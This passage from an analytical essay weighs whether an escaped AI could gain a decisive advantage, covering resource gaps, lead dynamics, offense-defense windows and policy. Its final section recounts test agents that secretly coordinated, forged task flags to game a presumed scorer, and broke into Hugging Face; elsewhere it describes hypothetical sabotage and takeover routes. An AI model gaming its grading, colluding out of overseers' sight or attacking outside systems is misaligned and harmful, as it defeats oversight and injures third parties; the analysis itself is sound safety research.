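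The incidents of mid-2026 partly fit the gradualist picture, since they became known while full escape was still hypothetical. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing an assigned task, so their behaviour is weak evidence about when an AI that wanted to take over would act.

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough and people act on it. Two years between the first large failed outbreak and the first successful one would allow time for repairs, new laws and changes in how companies guard their models, but three weeks would allow very little. Yudkowsky doubted that even a long warning would change much, citing the world's failure to rush to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic. And if the model in the previous section is right, people could not tell from a handful of failed attempts how close AIs were to the threshold.

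### The owner's head start

An AI that does escape starts with few resources. Xu and Shulman imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then uploads a copy of itself to the internet. In the simple version of the story, the copy outcompetes Alpha because only Alpha bears an "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make an AI serve its owner's purposes. Xu and Shulman object that Alpha would begin with 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources as the copy, so the tax would have to be very large for the copy to catch up.

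How long the copy takes to catch up with its owner depends on how fast each one's resources grow. Suppose the owner's resources double every six months and the copy's double every month. The copy then gains five-sixths of a doubling on its owner each month. A 100-fold gap is about 6.6 doublings, so the copy closes it in about eight months. The table shows how long catching up takes in this case and in two slower ones.

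| Copy's resources double every | 100-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 1,000,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Two months | 20 months | 40 months | 5 years |
| Three months | 40 months | 6 years 8 months | 10 years |

Even in the top row, the copy must multiply its resources about 16 million times to close a 1,000,000-fold gap in 24 months, because its former owner's resources grow 16-fold in that time. A copy that started with ten machines would need 160 million. It would also have to sustain this growth without a serious setback and improve itself on whatever hardware it could get, while its former owner trained newer models.

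Xu and Shulman give the example of a rogue employee with $100 million who competes with a trillion-dollar hedge fund. They calculate that an employee with "a 2x higher yearly growth rate" would need 13 years to catch up, which is right if the employee's capital doubles each year relative to the fund's. A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that the phrase could also mean returns of 10 per cent against 5, in which case catching up would take nearly two centuries. Hoagy added that money can move much faster when investors decide to hand it to someone else, as the growth of the asset manager BlackRock shows.

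Theft similarly changes the calculation, because a thief's growth depends on how much there is to steal and how well its owners guard it, rather than on reinvesting earnings as an honest business does. A doubling time of a month is not implausible for an AI that gets its resources by hacking. In the previous section's model, an outbreak only slightly past the threshold doubles in about three and a half weeks.

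Stealing compute from the owner also narrows the gap faster than stealing it from others, because the owner loses what the copy gains. Suppose Alpha has 100 units of compute and the copy has one. If the copy steals 50 units from other companies, it has 51 to Alpha's 100, but if it steals them from Alpha, it has 51 to Alpha's 50. However, stolen compute is easier to lose than bought compute, because the victim can cut the power, wipe the machines or call the police. A copy that started with one unit and doubled its compute every month would pass 100 units in the seventh month, but not if it lost most of its compute that month.

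Donald Hobson, another commenter, objected to measuring the contest in resources, since an AI might use money or weapons for its own ends while they still nominally belonged to someone else. Daniel Kokotajlo added that the copy of Alice still working for Alpha might quietly undermine the company's plans. If no amount of spending could make that copy loyal, Alpha's larger budget would buy more unreliable labor. These objections are strongest if the AI is much more capable than the people it faces. The size of the budget matters more if the company has other AIs it can trust.

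Xu and Shulman also argued that the copy has more resources than it seems to. The rogue employee knows the fund's trading strategies, which might be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than 0.01 per cent. Alice likewise has its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and could sell them to a rival company, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the trillion dollars it cost to train, that competition halves the available profits, and that Beta expects to win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to Beta, although these assumptions give an upper figure of $750 billion.

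Either sum would make an escaped AI one of the richest actors in the world, but it might earn less. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two competitors can undercut each other until prices fall close to the cost of production, which for software is very low. Xu replied that he was unsure what would happen in practice. Selling its weights is also a problem for an AI that wants a decisive lead, because the buyer gets the same capability. Alice will have strengthened a competitor if Beta can control the copy it buys, and will have a copy running on a wealthy buyer's computers if Beta cannot. The sale would help Alice to take over only if its copies stayed loyal to one another after the buyer tried to retrain them.

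### One project against the rest of the world

The economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side a decade before Christiano. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated, starting in late 2008, whether one local project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool. It develops tools that help improve one another, keeps the best versions to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been big enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

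Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team had a head start of many years in the most powerful technology of the century, and its tools were meant to speed up its own work. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

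Yudkowsky thought that the feedback loop in Engelbart's project was too weak. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better text editor saved Engelbart's programmers some time but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer.

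The two agreed more closely on what would make one competitor pull far ahead. Hanson listed factors that widen the gap, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that narrow it, such as leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on other firms for supplies. He observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their rivals. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

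An escaped AI would have trouble preventing such leaks. Each time defenders captured one of its servers, they could study the AI's methods and perhaps the model itself. Its lead in hacking would then last only until others had copied or blocked those methods. The AI could learn from its rivals in the same way, but a project that is ahead has more to lose from an exchange of secrets.

Computing power does not leak in this way. Yudkowsky pointed out in a November 2008 comment, more than ten years before Dai's, that many actors can use the same good design at once, whereas an AI that seized every weakly guarded computer online might go on to keep its rivals out of them. Hanson revised his list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions, and the published version has an entry called "Grab It First": if a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth, the first to seize it can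 gain a further advantage.

This condition is a problem for Christiano's objection as well as for Dai's argument. If the computers that are easy to take are hard to hold, the weaker AIs that take them first will keep losing them, and many will be free when a stronger AI arrives. If they are easy to hold, the stronger AI will arrive too late, but only because a weaker, earlier AI already has them and can use them to get more.

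## The view that a lead can be decisive without a sudden jump

Christiano and Dai disagree about whether AI's power will jump suddenly, but a lead might become decisive even if it doesn't. On this middle view, AI improves step by step, with several projects close behind the leader, but one project still gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued for the middle view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published in August 2019 and republished by AI Impacts the following month. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still saw a 30 per cent or greater chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

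### How long a lead has to be

Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players so that someone 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910. Most of his other examples involved weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He thought one ship of a new type could often have beaten every ship of the old type combined.

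If he was right, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. None ever got that far ahead, and the leading powers kept one another in check. But if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and technology projects quite often lead their rivals by that much.

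Readers disputed the historical examples. One argued that the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the 1910 economy could not have supplied it. Kokotajlo replied that the army would have conquered western Europe before its fuel ran out and then used the industry there. The same reader pointed out that the United States had a lead of roughly 30 years when it invaded Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, yet the invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure what lesson to draw for AI.

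Another reader objected that the figure of 30 years applies to countries that are already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double in size about 17 times to match the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that he thought income was a poor measure of how close anyone is to taking over. He gave the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's people and income and ruled it three years later.

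### A project that keeps its ideas to itself

Kokotajlo built a simple model to show that one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined, contrary to what many people assume. In the model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use the ideas it has hoarded and all published ones.

Suppose the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, the leading project finds another 60 and keeps them secret, and its closest rival does the same with 50. After five years the leader can use 5,300 ideas and the rival 5,250. The rest of the world has discovered far more than the leader has, but no single competitor can use as many ideas as the leader. The gap between the leader and its closest rival widens by ten ideas a year, or by more if having ideas makes it easier to find new ones.

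Hoarding ideas fails if they leak. Kokotajlo expected faster progress to bring only slightly more leaks and spying, because companies would still be made up of people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than a company does.

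In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, and the best of them is a year ahead. Halfway through the takeoff, its lead has shrunk to six months. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he had assumed, it equals only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30 years he thought decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

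Christiano's main objection was that a project refusing to sell its technology would earn less than its competitors, buy less compute and fall behind. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was then losing about a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit. A backer can cover such losses in a slow economy, but when AI is rapidly expanding the economy, a backer who can afford the leading project this year may be unable to afford it next year unless their money grows as fast as everyone else's. Dai suggested that a company could avoid this problem by selling the use of an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project.

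The two men had fairly similar views about governments. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes a comment in which Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. He doubted that a company could do it.

### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo wrote that review himself in January 2021 to report an error that none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

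Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and each project gains ten ideas a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If both projects speed up to 100 ideas a year, the rival can get there in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 300 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace. Faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has, by the same proportion.

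The review compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. The same is true of the projects if each relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars along, and the time gap shrinks greatly.

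Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that nearly the opposite was true, because the more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to keep a decisive lead. He agreed with a reader, however, that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage, as his title said. He thought a single corporation would probably gain one if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, which would help a leader, but he did not know whether this would make up for the shrinking lead.

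The corrected argument therefore depends on how concentrated research is, and much less on how fast it goes.

### An edge in one skill

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) argued that a hard takeoff, in which an AI rapidly becomes far better than people at everything, would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but isn't necessary, because an AI needs only some offensive ability that overcomes humanity's defences. Sotala suggested that people had concentrated on hard takeoffs because an AI vastly superior in every respect can be assumed to have such an ability.

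Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, and moderately good at production and logistics. It causes plagues that shatter human society, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one such skill might be enough for a decisive advantage. Arguments about how far intelligence can rise above the human level would then matter much less.

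The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Sotala quotes, gives reasons to think that attackers have the easier task. They adopt new technology sooner than police and other defensive institutions, and they have no bureaucracy or laws to slow them down. But Schneier says society usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying system. Ruling the world may take many successful attacks, even if one is enough to cause a disaster.

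An AI would also gain little by destroying people if it still needed them to run the power stations that supply its electricity. Sotala therefore thought that an AI would need to be able to rebuild as well as attack, unless it believed that people were about to destroy it and decided to take the risk. One reader noted that this protection will weaken as people automate more of their infrastructure.

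Pimpale points out that the same capability may be decisive for one actor and not for another, and this applies to AIs too. Sotala compares an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi with one designed to make living people happy. The first might accept any amount of destruction, while the second would need a takeover that killed few people, which probably takes more capability.

### A ladder with no decisive rung

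Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) aimed *Against racing to AGI* at governments that hope to dominate the world by building AGI first. They number the levels of AI capability from 1 upwards. They write that people who favour a race seem to imagine some level N at which an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, including a rival at level N − 1. There may be no such level, since an AI at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 without being decisive against one at level 29.

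*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) had made much the same point, and added that the leader might hit a bottleneck while others catch up.

If the ladder is like this, a project gains very little by reaching any particular level first. But its lead could still be decisive if the levels come quickly, because it may then be many levels ahead. Suppose each level adds about 27 Elo points of fighting strength, so that 15 levels add about 400. These invented figures illustrate what happens to a project with a six-month lead.

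| Time to climb one level | Levels ahead | Chance of winning a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 54% |
| Five weeks | 5 | 68% |
| Twelve days | 15 | 91% |

No single step in this example matters much, and there is no sudden jump. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describing roughly this situation when he wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". For that to happen, the leader must keep its six-month lead while everything speeds up, and Kokotajlo's correction explains why that is difficult when projects share most of their progress.

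Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to expect the gap to stay small. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing ahead, partly because a rival can train its own system on the answers the leader's system gives. A rival can also steal the model, which could wipe out a lead of 15 levels overnight if the thief knows how to run and improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. A state that expects to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

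The ladder conflicts with Dai's argument, which requires the level at which hacking begins to snowball to matter a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show only that nobody should take such a level for granted, not that it is impossible. Their examples are also about states with armies and factories, and skill at seizing computers could have a threshold even if military strength does not.

### RAND's model of two economies

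In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modelled part of this dispute mathematically. The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following economy: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. These gaps and differences in other capital determine the gap in income. Sytsma calls an advantage decisive if the gaps reinforce one another so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

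The simplest version leaves out the hardware. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured in logarithms, so that equal steps stand for equal ratios:

- rate of change of x = a × x + b × z
- rate of change of z = c × x + d × z

Imitation closes the gaps, which makes a and d negative. b measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and c how much better AI encourages wider use. The gaps still grow if b × c is larger than a × d. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, each gap on its own would shrink at 20 per cent a year, and a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is only 0.01, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though the follower is still copying the leader as fast as before.

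Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. A second way to gain a lasting lead is a hardware moat, in which the leader spends its extra income on data centres, uses them to run more AI, learns from running it and earns even more. The third is an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and following each run for 20 years. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. In just over half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. The gaps also grew in the remaining runs, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start had little effect on whether the gaps grew, but it considerably affected how large they became.

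The "just over half" depends on the inputs Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Such gaps appeared in roughly 78 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 5 per cent of those without one. Nearly all the gaps in the runs without one came from the hardware moat, and only two came from the flywheel alone. In this model, a lead can therefore become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion, but it seldom does.

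An intelligence explosion also makes it harder for a follower to hold the leader back. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Weaker measures taken earlier generally did better than stronger ones taken later.

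In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the hundredfold gap typically took about 10 years to appear with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though in the fastest runs it took only three. Sytsma warns that the model measures income, not military or political power, and leaves out alliances and third parties. A country with a hundredth of its rival's income may still have nuclear weapons. The model also assumes that people keep control of their AI, so it doesn't cover an escape.

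### From states and companies to an escaped AI

An escaped AI has no territory, taxpayers or legal income, but in some respects this matters less than it seems. It does not need investors who want a profit, it has no employees for a rival to bribe or hire away, and it can easily copy itself. The economies Sytsma describes need time to put better AI to use because firms have to adopt it, whereas an escaped AI, limited mainly by its hardware, could install an improvement on every machine it holds within hours.

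But the comparison with a rich country fails on hardware, because a country can fall behind for a year and survive, while an escaped AI could lose almost all its machines in that time. In Sytsma's model, a hardware lead left to itself fades at between 10 and 37 per cent a year. A botnet that lost half its machines every month without replacing them would have about one in 4,000 left after a year. To keep a hardware lead, an escaped AI would have to keep replacing lost machines until the lead became decisive, which in the arguments about states and companies takes months at best and often years.

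Kokotajlo's correction is a further difficulty. A newly escaped AI with a thousandth of the world's computing power would do only a tiny part of the world's AI research. It could read what others publish, but so could its rivals, and it would no longer automatically get its developer's secret advances. Any initial lead would therefore tend to shrink. The AI could avoid this by seizing a large share of the world's hardware early, but its lead would then come from the kind of snowballing Dai described.

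Threats work differently too. A state can bomb a rival's data centre, but an AI spread over thousands of other people's computers has no single site to bomb. On the other hand, a state that attacks a rival's data centre risks a war, while the owner of a hijacked server can switch it off with no comparable risk.

Sotala's argument applies better to an escaped AI, because an edge in one offensive skill does not require a large economy. But the AI must also be able to rebuild afterwards, which is harder without its own power stations or factories.

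An AI might avoid most of these problems by gaining control of an organisation that already has territory, money and legal rights. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", usually after its own AIs have taken over the corporation. In a similar scenario from Sotala, Google follows an AI's advice on strategy. The AI hides code in its work that sabotages other companies' AI projects, until Google dominates the world and the AI effectively runs Google. The AIs in these scenarios don't have to escape, and doing so would mean giving up the data centres, income and lawyers already at their disposal.

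## The view that the first escape is decisive only during a short period

The fourth position accepts much of Wei Dai's threshold argument but applies it only to a period of some months, when an escaped AI might be able to seize computers faster than anyone could take them back. Before then, it would be too weak. Afterwards, owners would have fixed the flaws it needed, or other AIs of similar strength would oppose it.

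No single author has set out the whole view. Several people contributed parts of it, and some of them would reject the rest. Dai proposed the threshold, and Christiano contributed the objection that weaker systems will already hold the easy targets. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) gave a mathematical reason to expect an attacker's advantage to grow and then shrink. In 2026, people at OpenAI began to warn that defenders had a limited "window" to act.

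### Four conditions

For the first escape to be decisive, four things would have to be true at the same time:

1. The AI seizes machines faster than defenders remove it from them, which in the earlier model means that R is above 1.
2. Owners have not yet strengthened their systems against an AI of that level.
3. No comparable AI is loose on the internet or working for the defenders.
4. The seized machines give the AI enough power to matter, for example by running many more copies or training a better successor.

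If the four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 16. But they are not independent, because a large and sudden gain in ability would make all of the first three more likely.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an AI that copies itself out normally leaves an equally capable original with its developer. The developer could use the original to hunt for the copy and repair the flaws it exploits. The escaped AI would lack an equal opponent only if the developer could not trust the original, acted too slowly or withheld it from the people under attack. Something like this withholding happened in mid-2026. According to *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face could not use the most advanced models of either OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack on it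 and plan a defence.

Owners will not all strengthen their systems at the same time either. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, points out that any forecast of a defensive advantage assumes companies invest in defence. Those that don't could stay vulnerable for years. However, their office computers may be of little use to an AI that needs data-centre hardware, and the companies that own such hardware can usually afford better security. The period might therefore end for the most valuable machines long before the rest.

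### How the period opens and closes

Suppose an AI first has the necessary ability in month 0, a rival system matches it in month 3, and owners have repaired the main weaknesses by month 6. The first AI has three months, because the rival arrives before the repairs are finished. If it doesn't escape until month 2, it has one month.

The AI's advantage is decisive only if it can secure its position in that time. By Pimpale's test, it would have to be able by month 3 to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. An AI that controlled a million machines by then but could not hold back the rival would face an equal opponent, possibly one backed by governments and the owners of large data centres.

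Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why repairs might eventually end the attacker's advantage. In the model, a defender's software contains a fixed number of flaws, N, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and repairs D, the attacker has, on average, A × (N − D)/N usable flaws left. The table applies this formula to software with 100 flaws.

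| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker searches equally hard | Usable flaws if the attacker searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, better tools leave the attacker fewer and fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which a defending army leaves gaps along a border until it is large enough to cover all of it.

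The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, and assumes that a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used the same AI to search the same code, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on AI and software security, applies similar reasoning to current systems. It predicts that AI that finds flaws will eventually favour defenders, after "a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027". One reason for the difficulty is that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who is slow to install it becomes easier to attack.

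Events in 2026 suggest rough dates for this period. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and gave it only to about 50 partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that by August companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with hacking abilities only a few months behind those of the most advanced models.

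OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* uses the term "defender's window" for this head start over attackers who use open-weight models. The fourth position is about an escaped AI's advantage instead, but both advantages could exist in the same months. While the most advanced model is ahead of everything criminals can download, its owner can use it to repair the world's software. If that model escaped during those months, it would also be ahead of every AI outside a few companies.

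### An identifiable moment, but a narrow one

Someone who holds this view can still think the threshold deserves close study, because researchers could estimate how close R is to 1 by measuring how often an AI breaks into realistic networks, copies itself and survives attempts to remove it. When R is near 1, modest precautions would have unusually large effects. In the earlier model, lowering R from 1.1 to 0.95 turns an outbreak that might grow without limit into one that reaches 20 sites on average before ending.

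But the threshold is a poor basis for a whole account of AI risk. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the takeoff debate, notes that people who expect continuous progress can agree that a fast takeoff will follow once its preconditions are in place. They also expect serious problems, perhaps even threats to human survival, to appear earlier.

The danger would not end with the period either. People could still gradually hand over control to AIs, as in one of Sotala's scenarios, and an AI that already worked inside a company or government would not need hijacked servers. A government that worried only about the threshold might relax in month 6, even though only one route to takeover had become harder.

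### Three replies

Defenders of the threshold argument can reply that three months may be enough. In the model with sites that last a week on average, an AI at R = 1.2 would multiply its sites about 13-fold in three months, but one at R = 2 would multiply them more than 400,000-fold if it did not run out of targets. The AI might also gain time by sabotaging the rival's training in month 2, so that the rival did not arrive in month 3. A short period is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a slow-spreading AI would gain a decisive advantage than to doubt that a fast-spreading one would.

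Another reply is that the period could reopen. If each new generation of AI finds kinds of flaw that the previous one could not recognise, owners will need another round of repairs soon after finishing the last. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the programs people had checked with it, partly because nobody had looked closely at most of those programs before. If so, no later model could find as many old flaws in those programs.

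That estimate is the author's best guess and covers only the programs checked. The essay also lists exceptions, including errors that depend on the precise timing of events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The author is least sure how far AI could go with the cryptographic weaknesses.

An intruder does not always need an undiscovered flaw. Brockman notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also used leaked login details. The essay therefore predicts that break-ins by AI will remain a problem even after undiscovered flaws become scarce. Fixing software flaws would weaken an escaped AI but might never bring R below 1 by itself.

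The third reply is that perhaps nobody will know when month 0 is. Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown OpenAI that it "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its own models. If a developer can make that mistake about a system it has tested, outsiders are unlikely to date the threshold correctly. In the example, owners who recognised the danger two months late and then began repairs would finish in month 8. The rival's arrival in month 3 would still help them, but only if the rival worked for the defenders or obstructed the first mover.

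This is a strong objection to any plan that starts when the period starts. It is weaker against measures that people take beforehand.

### What a short period means for policy

The length of the period depends partly on people's choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the balance between attackers and defenders depends in part on decisions about access to models, research funding and standards for releasing models. The table changes the dates in the example to show what some of these decisions might do. It counts months from the date on which the ability would otherwise have arrived, and assumes that owners can make their repairs without help from the new AI except where noted.

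| Change | Ability arrives | Rival matches it | Main weaknesses repaired | Length of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Defenders use the new AI before it can escape | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 2 | 2 months |
| All developers take four months longer | Month 4 | Month 7 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| All developers take six months longer | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 6 | None |
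| Rivals slow down only after month 0 | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months |

Slowing AI development is most useful before the ability arrives, because it gives defences time to catch up, but that is also when the danger is hardest to demonstrate. Slowing it afterwards could help an AI that has already escaped by holding back the systems that might oppose it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the general case for delay, arguing that safety work takes time at each stage and that developers who move on too soon may build something they cannot control. Amodei, who fears a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He would use that time mainly to make AI systems better aligned. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for developers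 to learn much about the dangers from them.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) calls the need for defences against other AIs the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. He describes the present as "a narrow window" for using the best models to protect critical systems. But he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, because he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

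The case for speed depends on what limits defenders. If they struggle to find their flaws, a smarter AI would move them more quickly through the dangerous middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If they already find flaws faster than they can install repairs, a smarter AI would mostly add to the backlog while making attackers more capable. OpenAI's experience suggests that installation is at least part of the problem. It put more than 250 people to work on its systems and still found that some repairs its engineers had approved were not running.

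Giving defenders the best models first could help in either case. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends such head starts on the grounds that speed is what matters in the near term, even if AI eventually favours defence. Companies could give a new model to small, trusted groups that test software and speed up repairs. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to fund hospitals, water utilities and other essential services that lack the staff or money to protect themselves.

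The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a new capability's appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". People can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner and by briefly delaying their spread. She doubts that they can prevent the spread indefinitely, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. But Toner is writing about criminals and terrorists, and says her argument does not cover takeover by AI. Although societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools that people use, they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people.

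Schneier draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a short American lead. He considers pauses, export controls and limits on access futile, since most apply in only one country and cannot affect models that people run on their own machines. Limits on access also deprive defenders of tools. This is a good objection to relying on a permanent national ban, but a weaker one to a short delay. If American companies were three months ahead and paused for longer, a foreign system would reach the threshold first, but owners would have three more months for repairs.

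## Can an AI get out, copy itself and keep running?

All four positions assume an AI that can escape its developer's control, copy itself to other machines and keep the copies running. In 2026 several AI systems escaped their test environments. In laboratories, AIs also copied models between machines, with some help. But full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October.

### The attack on Hugging Face

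The best-documented breakout began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started a routine test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent in the test must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in.

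Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to agents that had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July one of them turned an internal service for installing software into a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

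Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting these flags would have earned them perfect scores, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, though OpenAI had no such check.

The agents organised this work among themselves. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Some persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly spent to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might teach the others something. The coordination was flawed and some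 of it broke down into conflict, but Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have managed, however long it ran.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. One agent found working login details on 10 July. Early the next morning it gained access to files on Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined in.

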